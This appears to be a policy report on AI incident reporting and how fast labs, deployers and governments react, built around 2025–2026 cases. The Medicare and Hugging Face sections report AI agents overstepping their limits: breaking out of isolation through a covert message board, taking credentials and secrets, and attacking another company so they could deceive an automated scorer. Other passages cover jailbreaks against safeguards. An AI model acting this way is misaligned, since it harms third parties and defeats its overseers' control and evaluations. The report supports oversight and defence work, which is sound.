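In the older arrangement, the agency would rely on documentation and audits. Its internal auditors might not see how the model behaves inside the lab or what the analysts do with it every day, and outside auditors might have little access to the system. Percy and d'Avila Garcez expect the problems to come to light late and only in part.

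In the new arrangement, each layer watches for what it can see best. The platform through which the agency accesses the model might detect a pattern of use that suggests mass monitoring. The integrator, the company that assembled the system, might notice that the agency was no longer using it for its original purpose. The model provider might already have documented the model's tendency to infer sensitive facts. A monitoring body would combine these signals with reports from users and outsiders and decide how serious they were.

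The four steps show where this could fail. The platform could easily notice a sudden rise in requests, but might not be able to tell whether it came from mass surveillance or a large, lawful investigation. The agency knows which it is, but may have ordered the expansion itself. The provider's note about sensitive inferences is a general warning written in advance, so it would not show that this agency's analysts had begun to profile people. The analysts know about the workarounds first and have the least reason to report them. Percy and d'Avila Garcez recommend monitoring use and controlling access, but do not say which layer would catch the workarounds.

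The people under surveillance would have the strongest reason to complain, but they would probably not know about the system. They would depend on an analyst to speak up, a journalist to investigate or an auditor with enough access to ask what the agency was looking for.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez predict that their arrangement would identify problems earlier and allocate responsibility more clearly. This is plausible but untested, because they invented both the failures of the old arrangement and the successes of the new one. A test would compare how long similar agencies took to discover misuse with and without monitoring across the supply chain. It would also have to count false alarms, because a monitoring body that receives thousands of them may overlook a real warning.

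### Reporting channels in December 2026

The last of the four steps requires somewhere to send a warning. Percy and d'Avila Garcez would ideally combine mandatory, funded monitoring with informal reports from civil society and volunteers. Both kinds of channel existed by December 2026, but the mandatory ones mainly covered labs and very serious events.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
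|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but supports binding duties in the EU's AI Act |

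SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most mistakes that a deployer or private user would notice fall far below these thresholds.

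The European code covers more kinds of harm, including serious infringements of fundamental rights. It also recognises that a lab's first interpretation may be wrong. The lab updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Act itself requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Its requirement that organisations deploying high-risk AI systems report serious incidents does not apply yet.

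All three deadlines start once the lab discovers or suspects a problem, so they speed up reporting but do little to help labs detect problems. A lab that searches its logs less thoroughly will have less to report. The reports also go to public authorities, which might not be able to repair the system at risk.

Many countries have weaker arrangements or none. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses matter because they reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed. One example is the failed attempt to get malicious code into a public software project during the AI Security Institute's tests.

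Public databases accept a much wider range of events. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project whose editors review submissions and rely largely on news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents from the news automatically. These databases help developers learn from failures elsewhere, but a rise in their totals may reflect more press coverage as well as more failures. They also miss harms that victims never trace to an AI system.

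Outside researchers use a different channel, borrowed from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes the finding. For AI, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a body to pass reports to every company affected. Such a body would be useful because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on another company's model. Without legal protection, a researcher may fear losing her account or being sued for testing a model, so she may stay silent even after finding a flaw.

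None of these channels shows which group notices problems first. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but does not systematically record who discovered the problem. Percy and d'Avila Garcez write that users are often the first to discover weaknesses, but give no figures. In the agent intrusions of 2026, the organizations running the agents mostly noticed first. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each discovered for themselves what agents had done during their tests, but Hugging Face disclosed its own breach before OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents.

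OpenAI's later searches suggest how much organisations can miss. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents had done something nobody intended. It is unclear how many already knew. Any count based on these cases also favours labs, because they held detailed records of what their agents did. A flawed diagnosis in a hospital might leave no trace in a lab's logs.

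### The Medicare portal

One of those organisations was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model had trouble finding the answer and gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics service. There, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

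*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) dates the access to 18 June 2026. The timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time.

OpenAI had the evidence from the start in its records of the run, but it did not notice the intrusion until it reviewed billions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face breach. By 12 August, 54 days after the access, its security team had documented the incident internally. Services Australia could in principle have noticed sooner, since the intrusion took place on its own server, but it did not. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus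 Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not written to the agency.

OpenAI then waited another 29 days, until 10 September, before emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws. Sam Altman had met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a report by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

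Kwon gave two reasons for the delay and the choice of address. OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first, and its staff saw the matter as a technical problem to raise with technical counterparts. The first reason has some merit, because a hasty warning can be wrong, but this warning was wrong even after the extra weeks. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but said in a statement in late September that the model had retrieved some. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

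The agency then had to go through the same steps as OpenAI. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and the security team found it almost 36 hours later during its daily inbox check. The team began validating the claim on 14 September, after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but a warning marked as urgent and sent to the right officials could have saved several more days.

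OpenAI's review also found activity involving three other Australian bodies, and one of these cases shows why a lab and an affected organisation may need each other's information to observe a risk. The company's agents had found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve information from a Victorian Department of Health reporting system. OpenAI could see what the agents had retrieved, but it said that whether they should have had access depended on the department's policies. The department would know its own policies but might never have noticed the agents.

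In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. It said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and triggered an urgent review by staff. At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon said real-time monitoring had recently allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. That is much shorter than the 83 days for Medicare, but it is a single case and the figure comes from OpenAI.

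Searching old records is much harder. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and using about 7,000 specialised processors and its own AI models to search some 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Few deployers could afford a search on this scale, and none could search a lab's logs without that lab's cooperation.

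Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which both companies said they would welcome. The American rules would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt and there is no public sign that the model deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The European code is harder to apply. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but this one happened in Australia and involved an unreleased model. If Australia had required labs to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, the warning would have come about 26 days sooner than the 83 days it took. Only better monitoring, by the company or the agency, could have shortened the 54 days in which the evidence went unnoticed in OpenAI's records.

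## Why frontier labs can usually react fastest

OpenAI took 83 days to warn Services Australia about the Medicare breach, which sits badly with the claim that frontier labs usually react fastest. To judge the claim, it helps to divide reaction time into four parts:

1. Detection: someone notices a sign of the risk.
2. Tracing: someone works out what is causing it.
3. Decision: someone with the power to act chooses a measure.
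4. Execution: the measure takes effect.

If one actor notices the risk and another has to deal with it, the reaction time also includes the time a warning takes to pass between them. A lab that needs a month to notice a fault and a minute to repair it still takes about a month to react. In the Medicare case, detection alone took 54 days.

Reaction time should also be counted until a measure makes the risk smaller. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes ways to measure how long public institutions take to respond to the spread of AI-driven robots. Liu counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. That may be reasonable for gradual changes in the labour market, but it is too generous when a system is already hurting people, because a review does not protect anyone by itself.

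### Why a hosted model is quick to change

Most customers of a frontier lab use its model over the internet, on servers that the lab runs or rents, and never hold a copy themselves. The lab can change what all these customers receive by changing what runs on those servers, and the customers don't have to install anything. A carmaker with a faulty brake, by contrast, has to persuade each owner to bring the car to a garage.

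A lab can respond quickly to a problem in several ways. It can restore an earlier version of the model. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, without retraining. It can adjust its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. If the problem is one abusive customer, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, it can close the account without affecting other customers. If a model misbehaves during training, only the lab can stop the run, because nobody outside has access to it.

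A lab can also restore an earlier version before tracing the cause of a fault, as long as it knows the earlier version didn't have the same problem. This works only for faults introduced by a recent change, because if every version shares the flaw, there is no safe one to restore.

### What the other groups can do

The other five groups have their own measures, but most are slower, reach fewer people or depend on someone else to act.

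| Group | Typical measures | Usual time | Whom the measure protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Restore an old version, edit the system prompt, adjust filters, close accounts, stop a training run | Minutes to a day, or weeks for a newly trained filter | Everyone who uses the hosted model |
| Application developers | Switch off a feature, move to another model | Hours if a substitute is ready, otherwise weeks | Customers of that product |
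| Users, including deployers | Stop using the system, return to manual work | Minutes for one person, up to several days for an organisation | Themselves and the people they serve |
| Assessors | Warn the lab, publish findings, withhold a certificate | Days to months | Nobody, until someone acts on the findings |
| Market actors | Raise the alarm, withhold money or insurance, stop hosting the model | A day for a warning, months for a change of contract | Usually nobody, until the lab responds |
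| Governments | Issue an emergency order, block a service, impose a fine, pass a law | Hours or days for an emergency order, months for an investigation, usually years for a law | People in that country, and sometimes everyone |

These times are rough estimates based on recent cases and on how each measure works, because nobody has measured them systematically. They also exclude the time taken to detect a problem. In Percy and d'Avila Garcez's figure, assessors react faster than market actors, who react faster than governments. That order seems right for audits, contracts and statutes but is wrong for emergency orders, which can take effect on the day a minister signs them, whereas an assessor who finds a fault in minutes has no power to remove it.

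### A fault that takes 30 days to notice

Suppose a hosted model has a fault that its lab would need 30 days to notice and 1 hour to fix everywhere. A hospital using the model notices the fault in 10 minutes but needs a day to stop using it, because staff have to go back to paper forms.

If the hospital tells no one, it protects its own patients after about 24 hours, and everybody else waits 30 days and 1 hour. If it reports the fault and the report takes a day to reach the lab, the lab fixes the fault everywhere after about 25 hours (10 minutes plus 24 hours plus 1 hour), about an hour after the hospital protects itself. With 1,000 organisations using the model, the report reduces their combined exposure from about 720,000 hours to about 25,000.

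Cutting the lab's repair time from an hour to a minute would make little difference here, because the total would still be more than 24 hours. If the report arrived within an hour instead of a day, the total would drop to 2 hours and 10 minutes. The example assumes that the lab believes the report immediately and knows what to do. If it needed three days to reproduce the fault and choose a remedy, the total would be about four days, still far less than a month.

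In this example, the lab is the fastest actor only at carrying out a response, and it needs the hospital's report before it can act quickly. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how the parts of a response have worked in practice.

### GPT-4o: about four days

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Its staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, a change OpenAI said was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

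Users had the older model back about four days after the release was complete. Detecting the problem took roughly half of that time, deciding to roll back took hours, and doing it took about a day. OpenAI looked for the cause afterwards, and on 2 May it still had only an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have made the model sycophantic in combination. Only OpenAI could have restored the older model. A user could close ChatGPT, but she could not bring back the old version for herself or anyone else.

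The record looks less impressive when measured from the point at which testers raised doubts, before the release. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts but released it anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call". Withholding the update would have taken no time and would have protected everyone.

### Grok: about three weeks

The response to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was much slower. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let people alter any image on Musk's social network X, and some used it to digitally undress people without their consent, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*.

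Outsiders could see the results almost immediately. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in "minimal attire". The researchers used an AI model to estimate ages, and it classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger.

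Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after, DW reported. On 14 January, about three weeks after the button appeared, xAI announced restrictions on image editing for Grok's users and blocked some image generation based on the user's location, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

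The delay most likely came from xAI's decision-making. The images were hard to miss, since people were posting them on X itself, and their source was easy to trace because the problem had arrived with a new button. xAI may have needed time to build a filter that stopped the abuse but allowed harmless edits, but it could have switched off the button in the meantime. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reports that Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, criticised the subscriber limit for turning "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service". Downing Street also said the limit proved that X could move quickly when it wanted to.

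The delay harmed people. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) estimates that people generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. That total depends on the legal definition. Australia's regulator found that the images of children it had reviewed did not meet the country's threshold for such material, according to The Herald.

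The governments of Indonesia and Malaysia acted before xAI took its main measures. But their blocks were cruder, because they protected only people in those two countries and cut off the whole chatbot along with the button, while xAI could change one function for everyone.

Ofcom had to move more slowly. Under the Online Safety Act, it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company reply before it decides (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, said that Ofcom could go straight to court only in "rare circumstances" (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*).

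These steps protect companies from hasty or unfair decisions, but they take time. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and had not reached a final decision by mid-October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In December, Vergnolle still treated the European Commission's investigation as an open test of whether the EU could enforce its rules.

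The regulators may have influenced xAI long before any ruling. xAI introduced its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, but the timing proves little because the company was also under pressure from the press and other governments. Still, a regulator with slow formal powers can speed up a lab's decision by asking questions.

EU legislators eventually banned AI systems that produce such images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) dates the start of the ban to 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. That is fast for legislation, because the EU was already revising its AI Act and could add the ban to the revision.

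### Fable 5: a government decides, a lab executes

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A second version, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards.

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five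 other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government's warning came without prior communication. The accounts agree that the government gave Anthropic a 90-minute ultimatum, which Axios places at 1 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then signed a letter that required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

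Its status page announced the suspension at 00:50 UTC, or 8.50 p.m. in Washington, according to IsDown (2026), a service that collects outage notices. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter and roughly a day after Jassy's call.

Even so, Anthropic could not do everything alone. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that it had to ask Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in all regions. Application developers also had to react. Notion, which makes note-taking software, had disabled Fable 5 by 11.04 p.m. and moved its customers' custom agents to an older Claude model, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). A lab's changes to a model reach every product that uses it, so they can break all those products at once as well as repair them.

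In this case Amazon detected the problem, the US government decided how to respond, and Anthropic carried out the decision. The government acted quickly, but it relied on a lab that could switch off a hosted model in an evening.

The government gave little time to tracing, and it is still unclear how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said that the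 company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after more than 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Switching the model off had taken hours, while the targeted repair took more than two weeks, so how fast a lab can react depends on which measure is needed.

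The decision could also be faster and better if labs and governments agreed beforehand on what counts as serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

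### When the lab is not fastest

The lab's advantage largely disappears with open-weight models. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said after the GPT-4o case that "you can't roll these things back" if a model is open. A lab can publish a corrected version within an hour, but every organisation that runs its own copy must then decide to install it, and criminals who benefit from the fault would never do so. If half of the remaining faulty copies were corrected each week, about 6% would still have the fault after four weeks.

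Deployers and the companies that host copies for others can react fastest when a model's weights are public. In the Fable 5 case, one of the models that could reproduce the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. No government order to Anthropic could take that ability away from people who had already downloaded Kimi. A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to react later, so it has to do more of its safety work before release.

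Some harms arise only in the deployer's setting. Suppose a hospital connects a model to an old records system that cuts off long notes, and a patient's allergy warning is lost. The note was correct when it left the lab's servers, so the lab has nothing to repair. The lab could withdraw the model, but thousands of other customers would lose a working product. The hospital can disconnect the two systems in minutes. Liu describes a similar split for robots, where a model or cloud provider may control what the robots can do, but the effects appear where the robots are used.

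A lab may also have a commercial reason to wait. Grok's image tool attracted users, and xAI at first restricted it to those who paid. Anthropic had filed to go public when officials wanted it to withdraw Fable 5, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its reluctance came from technical judgement, commercial worry or both. This is a reason to let somebody without a stake in the product decide in serious cases. But governments have interests too, and the Trump administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

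Labs that host their own models are therefore usually the fastest to carry out a response, and they are often the only ones who can protect everyone from a fault in the model itself. The evidence does not show that they are also the fastest to detect a problem or decide what to do about it. Three prominent cases also cannot establish what usually happens, especially since a fault that a lab quietly repairs in an hour may never become public.

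### From being able to act to having to act

Being able to act fastest does not by itself create a duty to act. A strong swimmer who walks past a pond where a stranger's child is drowning can act faster than anyone else, and most people would say that she should. Their judgement also depends on her knowing about the child, having a real chance of success and sacrificing little to help. English law would generally not punish her for walking on unless she had some connection to the danger, for example because she had pushed the child in or was the lifeguard on duty.

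A lab that can reduce a risk has a duty to do so when the same further conditions hold. The lab must know about the risk, or would have discovered it with reasonable care. The measure must be likely to reduce the risk without imposing a burden out of proportion to the danger, including any burden on people who rely on the model. There must also be a reason why the risk is the lab's concern. Labs can rarely deny that there is one, because they made the model, control it and earn money from it.

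OpenAI met all these conditions by the Sunday after the GPT-4o release, when it knew about the fault and had a safe version to restore. xAI met them by 5 January at the latest, when Ofcom contacted X, and probably earlier. X also had an explicit legal duty to act in Britain, where the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks of significant changes in advance and to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it.

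Fable 5 is a harder case. Anthropic knew about the jailbreak and could act within hours, but withdrawing the model would have protected hardly anyone if weaker models offered attackers the same help. If Anthropic's evidence is right, it had a duty to investigate and fix the jailbreak, but perhaps not to withdraw the model. The case for withdrawal was stronger if officials had reason to believe that the jailbreak exposed abilities no other model had. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

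If speed alone determined who must act, a lab could shrink its duties by becoming slower. It could stop keeping logs, delete old versions or leave warnings unread, and then truthfully say that it had been unable to respond in time. A duty to react must therefore include a duty to stay able to react. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of customers' data from Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, although it says the policy has real drawbacks with customers.

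## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as a test of reaction speed

Labs have the most control over a model before its release, when it runs only on their own systems and no customer depends on it, so they should react fastest then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Both companies later published detailed timelines, which show who knew about the danger and how long each took to act.

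The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents could install software from a shared internal service, which they used to exchange messages and reach the internet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026.

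| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | During training, agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop | OpenAI's security responders |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline | OpenAI's incident leaders, who do not grasp the importance of the message board |
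| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The public, though nobody has identified the source |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the link, tells Hugging Face and begins wider containment | Both companies |
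| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the models involved | OpenAI |

### Where OpenAI's 55 days went

Someone at OpenAI first noticed a sign of trouble 55 days before the company discovered that its agents had attacked another company, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating.

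An earlier reaction might also have changed the model that later led the attack. Training for a "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, 16 days after the sighting, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff. That model could use the same internal service during training. OpenAI later found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded this. Closing the route to the internet in May would have given the model fewer opportunities to learn this behaviour.

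The delay after the June alert instead came from a wrong decision about a problem OpenAI partly understood. Security responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the wider network, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. Another 23 days passed before OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face.

The advice is easier to understand from the staff's position. A test of hacking skill produces activity that looks like hacking, so most of these alerts may be harmless. If only one in 200 alerts signalled a dangerous escape, staff who always let the run continue would be right 99.5% of the time.

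But being right most of the time is a poor standard when mistakes do serious harm. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of harm, multiplied by its severity, exceeds the disruption from stopping. If the probability is one in 200, the harm only has to be more than 200 times as bad as the interruption. An interruption on 27 June would have delayed some test results, but no customers depended on the run. After the breach, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to a post by Rob T. Lee for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation.

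Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agents that entered Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July. OpenAI would have had to suspend all similar tests until it understood what the agents were doing.

It had a good opportunity to do so on 5 July. The agents' activity had overloaded the internal service, and responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline that day and reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July. OpenAI responded quickly to the software flaw, but the agents' behaviour was also a problem. It rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and resumed testing. By shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

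The alert came at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17.37, about five and a half hours later. OpenAI dates its first containment measures against the Hugging Face breach to 20 July, which would make the interval about a day. Five and a half hours was slow compared with the agents, though it might be respectable for a human team on a Sunday. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine underlying their test environment.

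The shutdown then took nine days. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that it had ended all work with this family of models. It stopped training and running the model behind the attack on 25 July and shut down another version on 29 July. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in one evening. Customers reached Fable 5 through a few controlled services, whereas a lab may have versions of a research model in many experiments and has to find them all.

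### Hugging Face's faster response

Hugging Face reacted faster than OpenAI, even though it had no control over the agents. The agents first extracted secret data from its servers at 04.38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14.14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze. That is about 58 hours from first entry to containment. OpenAI began stopping the agents more than 11 days after they had regained access to the internet.

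Hugging Face's monitoring also had flaws. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credited a system in which language models sort through security alerts. But according to noze, the company's fuller report acknowledged that several security tools had produced signals during the attack and that nobody had combined them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

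Hugging Face had an advantage because an intruder on its production servers had no innocent explanation. At OpenAI, the same kind of activity could look like a hacking test that was going well. A lab may therefore have more information than the victim but find it harder to interpret.

However, Hugging Face could protect only itself. After it shut the agents out, they kept attacking OpenAI's systems for another six days, and only OpenAI could stop them.

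The two companies also needed each other to work out what had happened. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, though it is unclear whether it had done so by 17 July. If it had, comparing evidence that day could have revealed the connection three days sooner, before the agents read the secrets on 19 July.

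Hugging Face is normally part of the AI supply chain, but in this incident it was in the position of the patient in Brown's X-ray example. The fastest effective reaction came from a party outside the six groups that Percy and d'Avila Garcez list.

### When safeguards block the investigators

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. It first submitted the data to commercial models over the internet. Their safeguards blocked the work because the data contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

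It is unclear how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals. It estimated that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, so a company without a substitute model could lose days while responding to a breach. Hugging Face did not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards, and it shared its experience with the providers.

A lab's obligations to investigators depend partly on its connection to the harm. OpenAI's agents caused the breach, so it owed Hugging Face a prompt warning and any records that would help repair the damage. It gave the warning on the day it linked its agents to the breach, and contributed to Hugging Face's technical report. Anthropic did not cause the breach, so its obligation is weaker. But it sells a tool that defenders use and decides who may use it for security work, so it should at least offer genuine investigators a way to get access.

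A lab cannot unblock everyone who claims to be investigating an attack. The GTG-1002 group used such a story to deceive Claude. It would be safer to verify response teams before an emergency and give their accounts broader permissions, but still log what they do. Small organisations that had not registered would need someone at the lab who could check their identity within hours.

Lee advises companies to test a capable open-weight model before they need one, because "an exception process is not a fallback." This is sensible even if labs improve their access arrangements. Hugging Face also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on its own systems by running the model itself. Labs cannot withdraw a dangerous capability once they release a model's weights, but in this case the model's independence from the lab helped a defender.

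### What the assessors could check

The main outside assessment came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. It appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the breach ended.

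Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Many people had assumed that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already produce them. Hiding the answers better would therefore have done little to prevent the attack.

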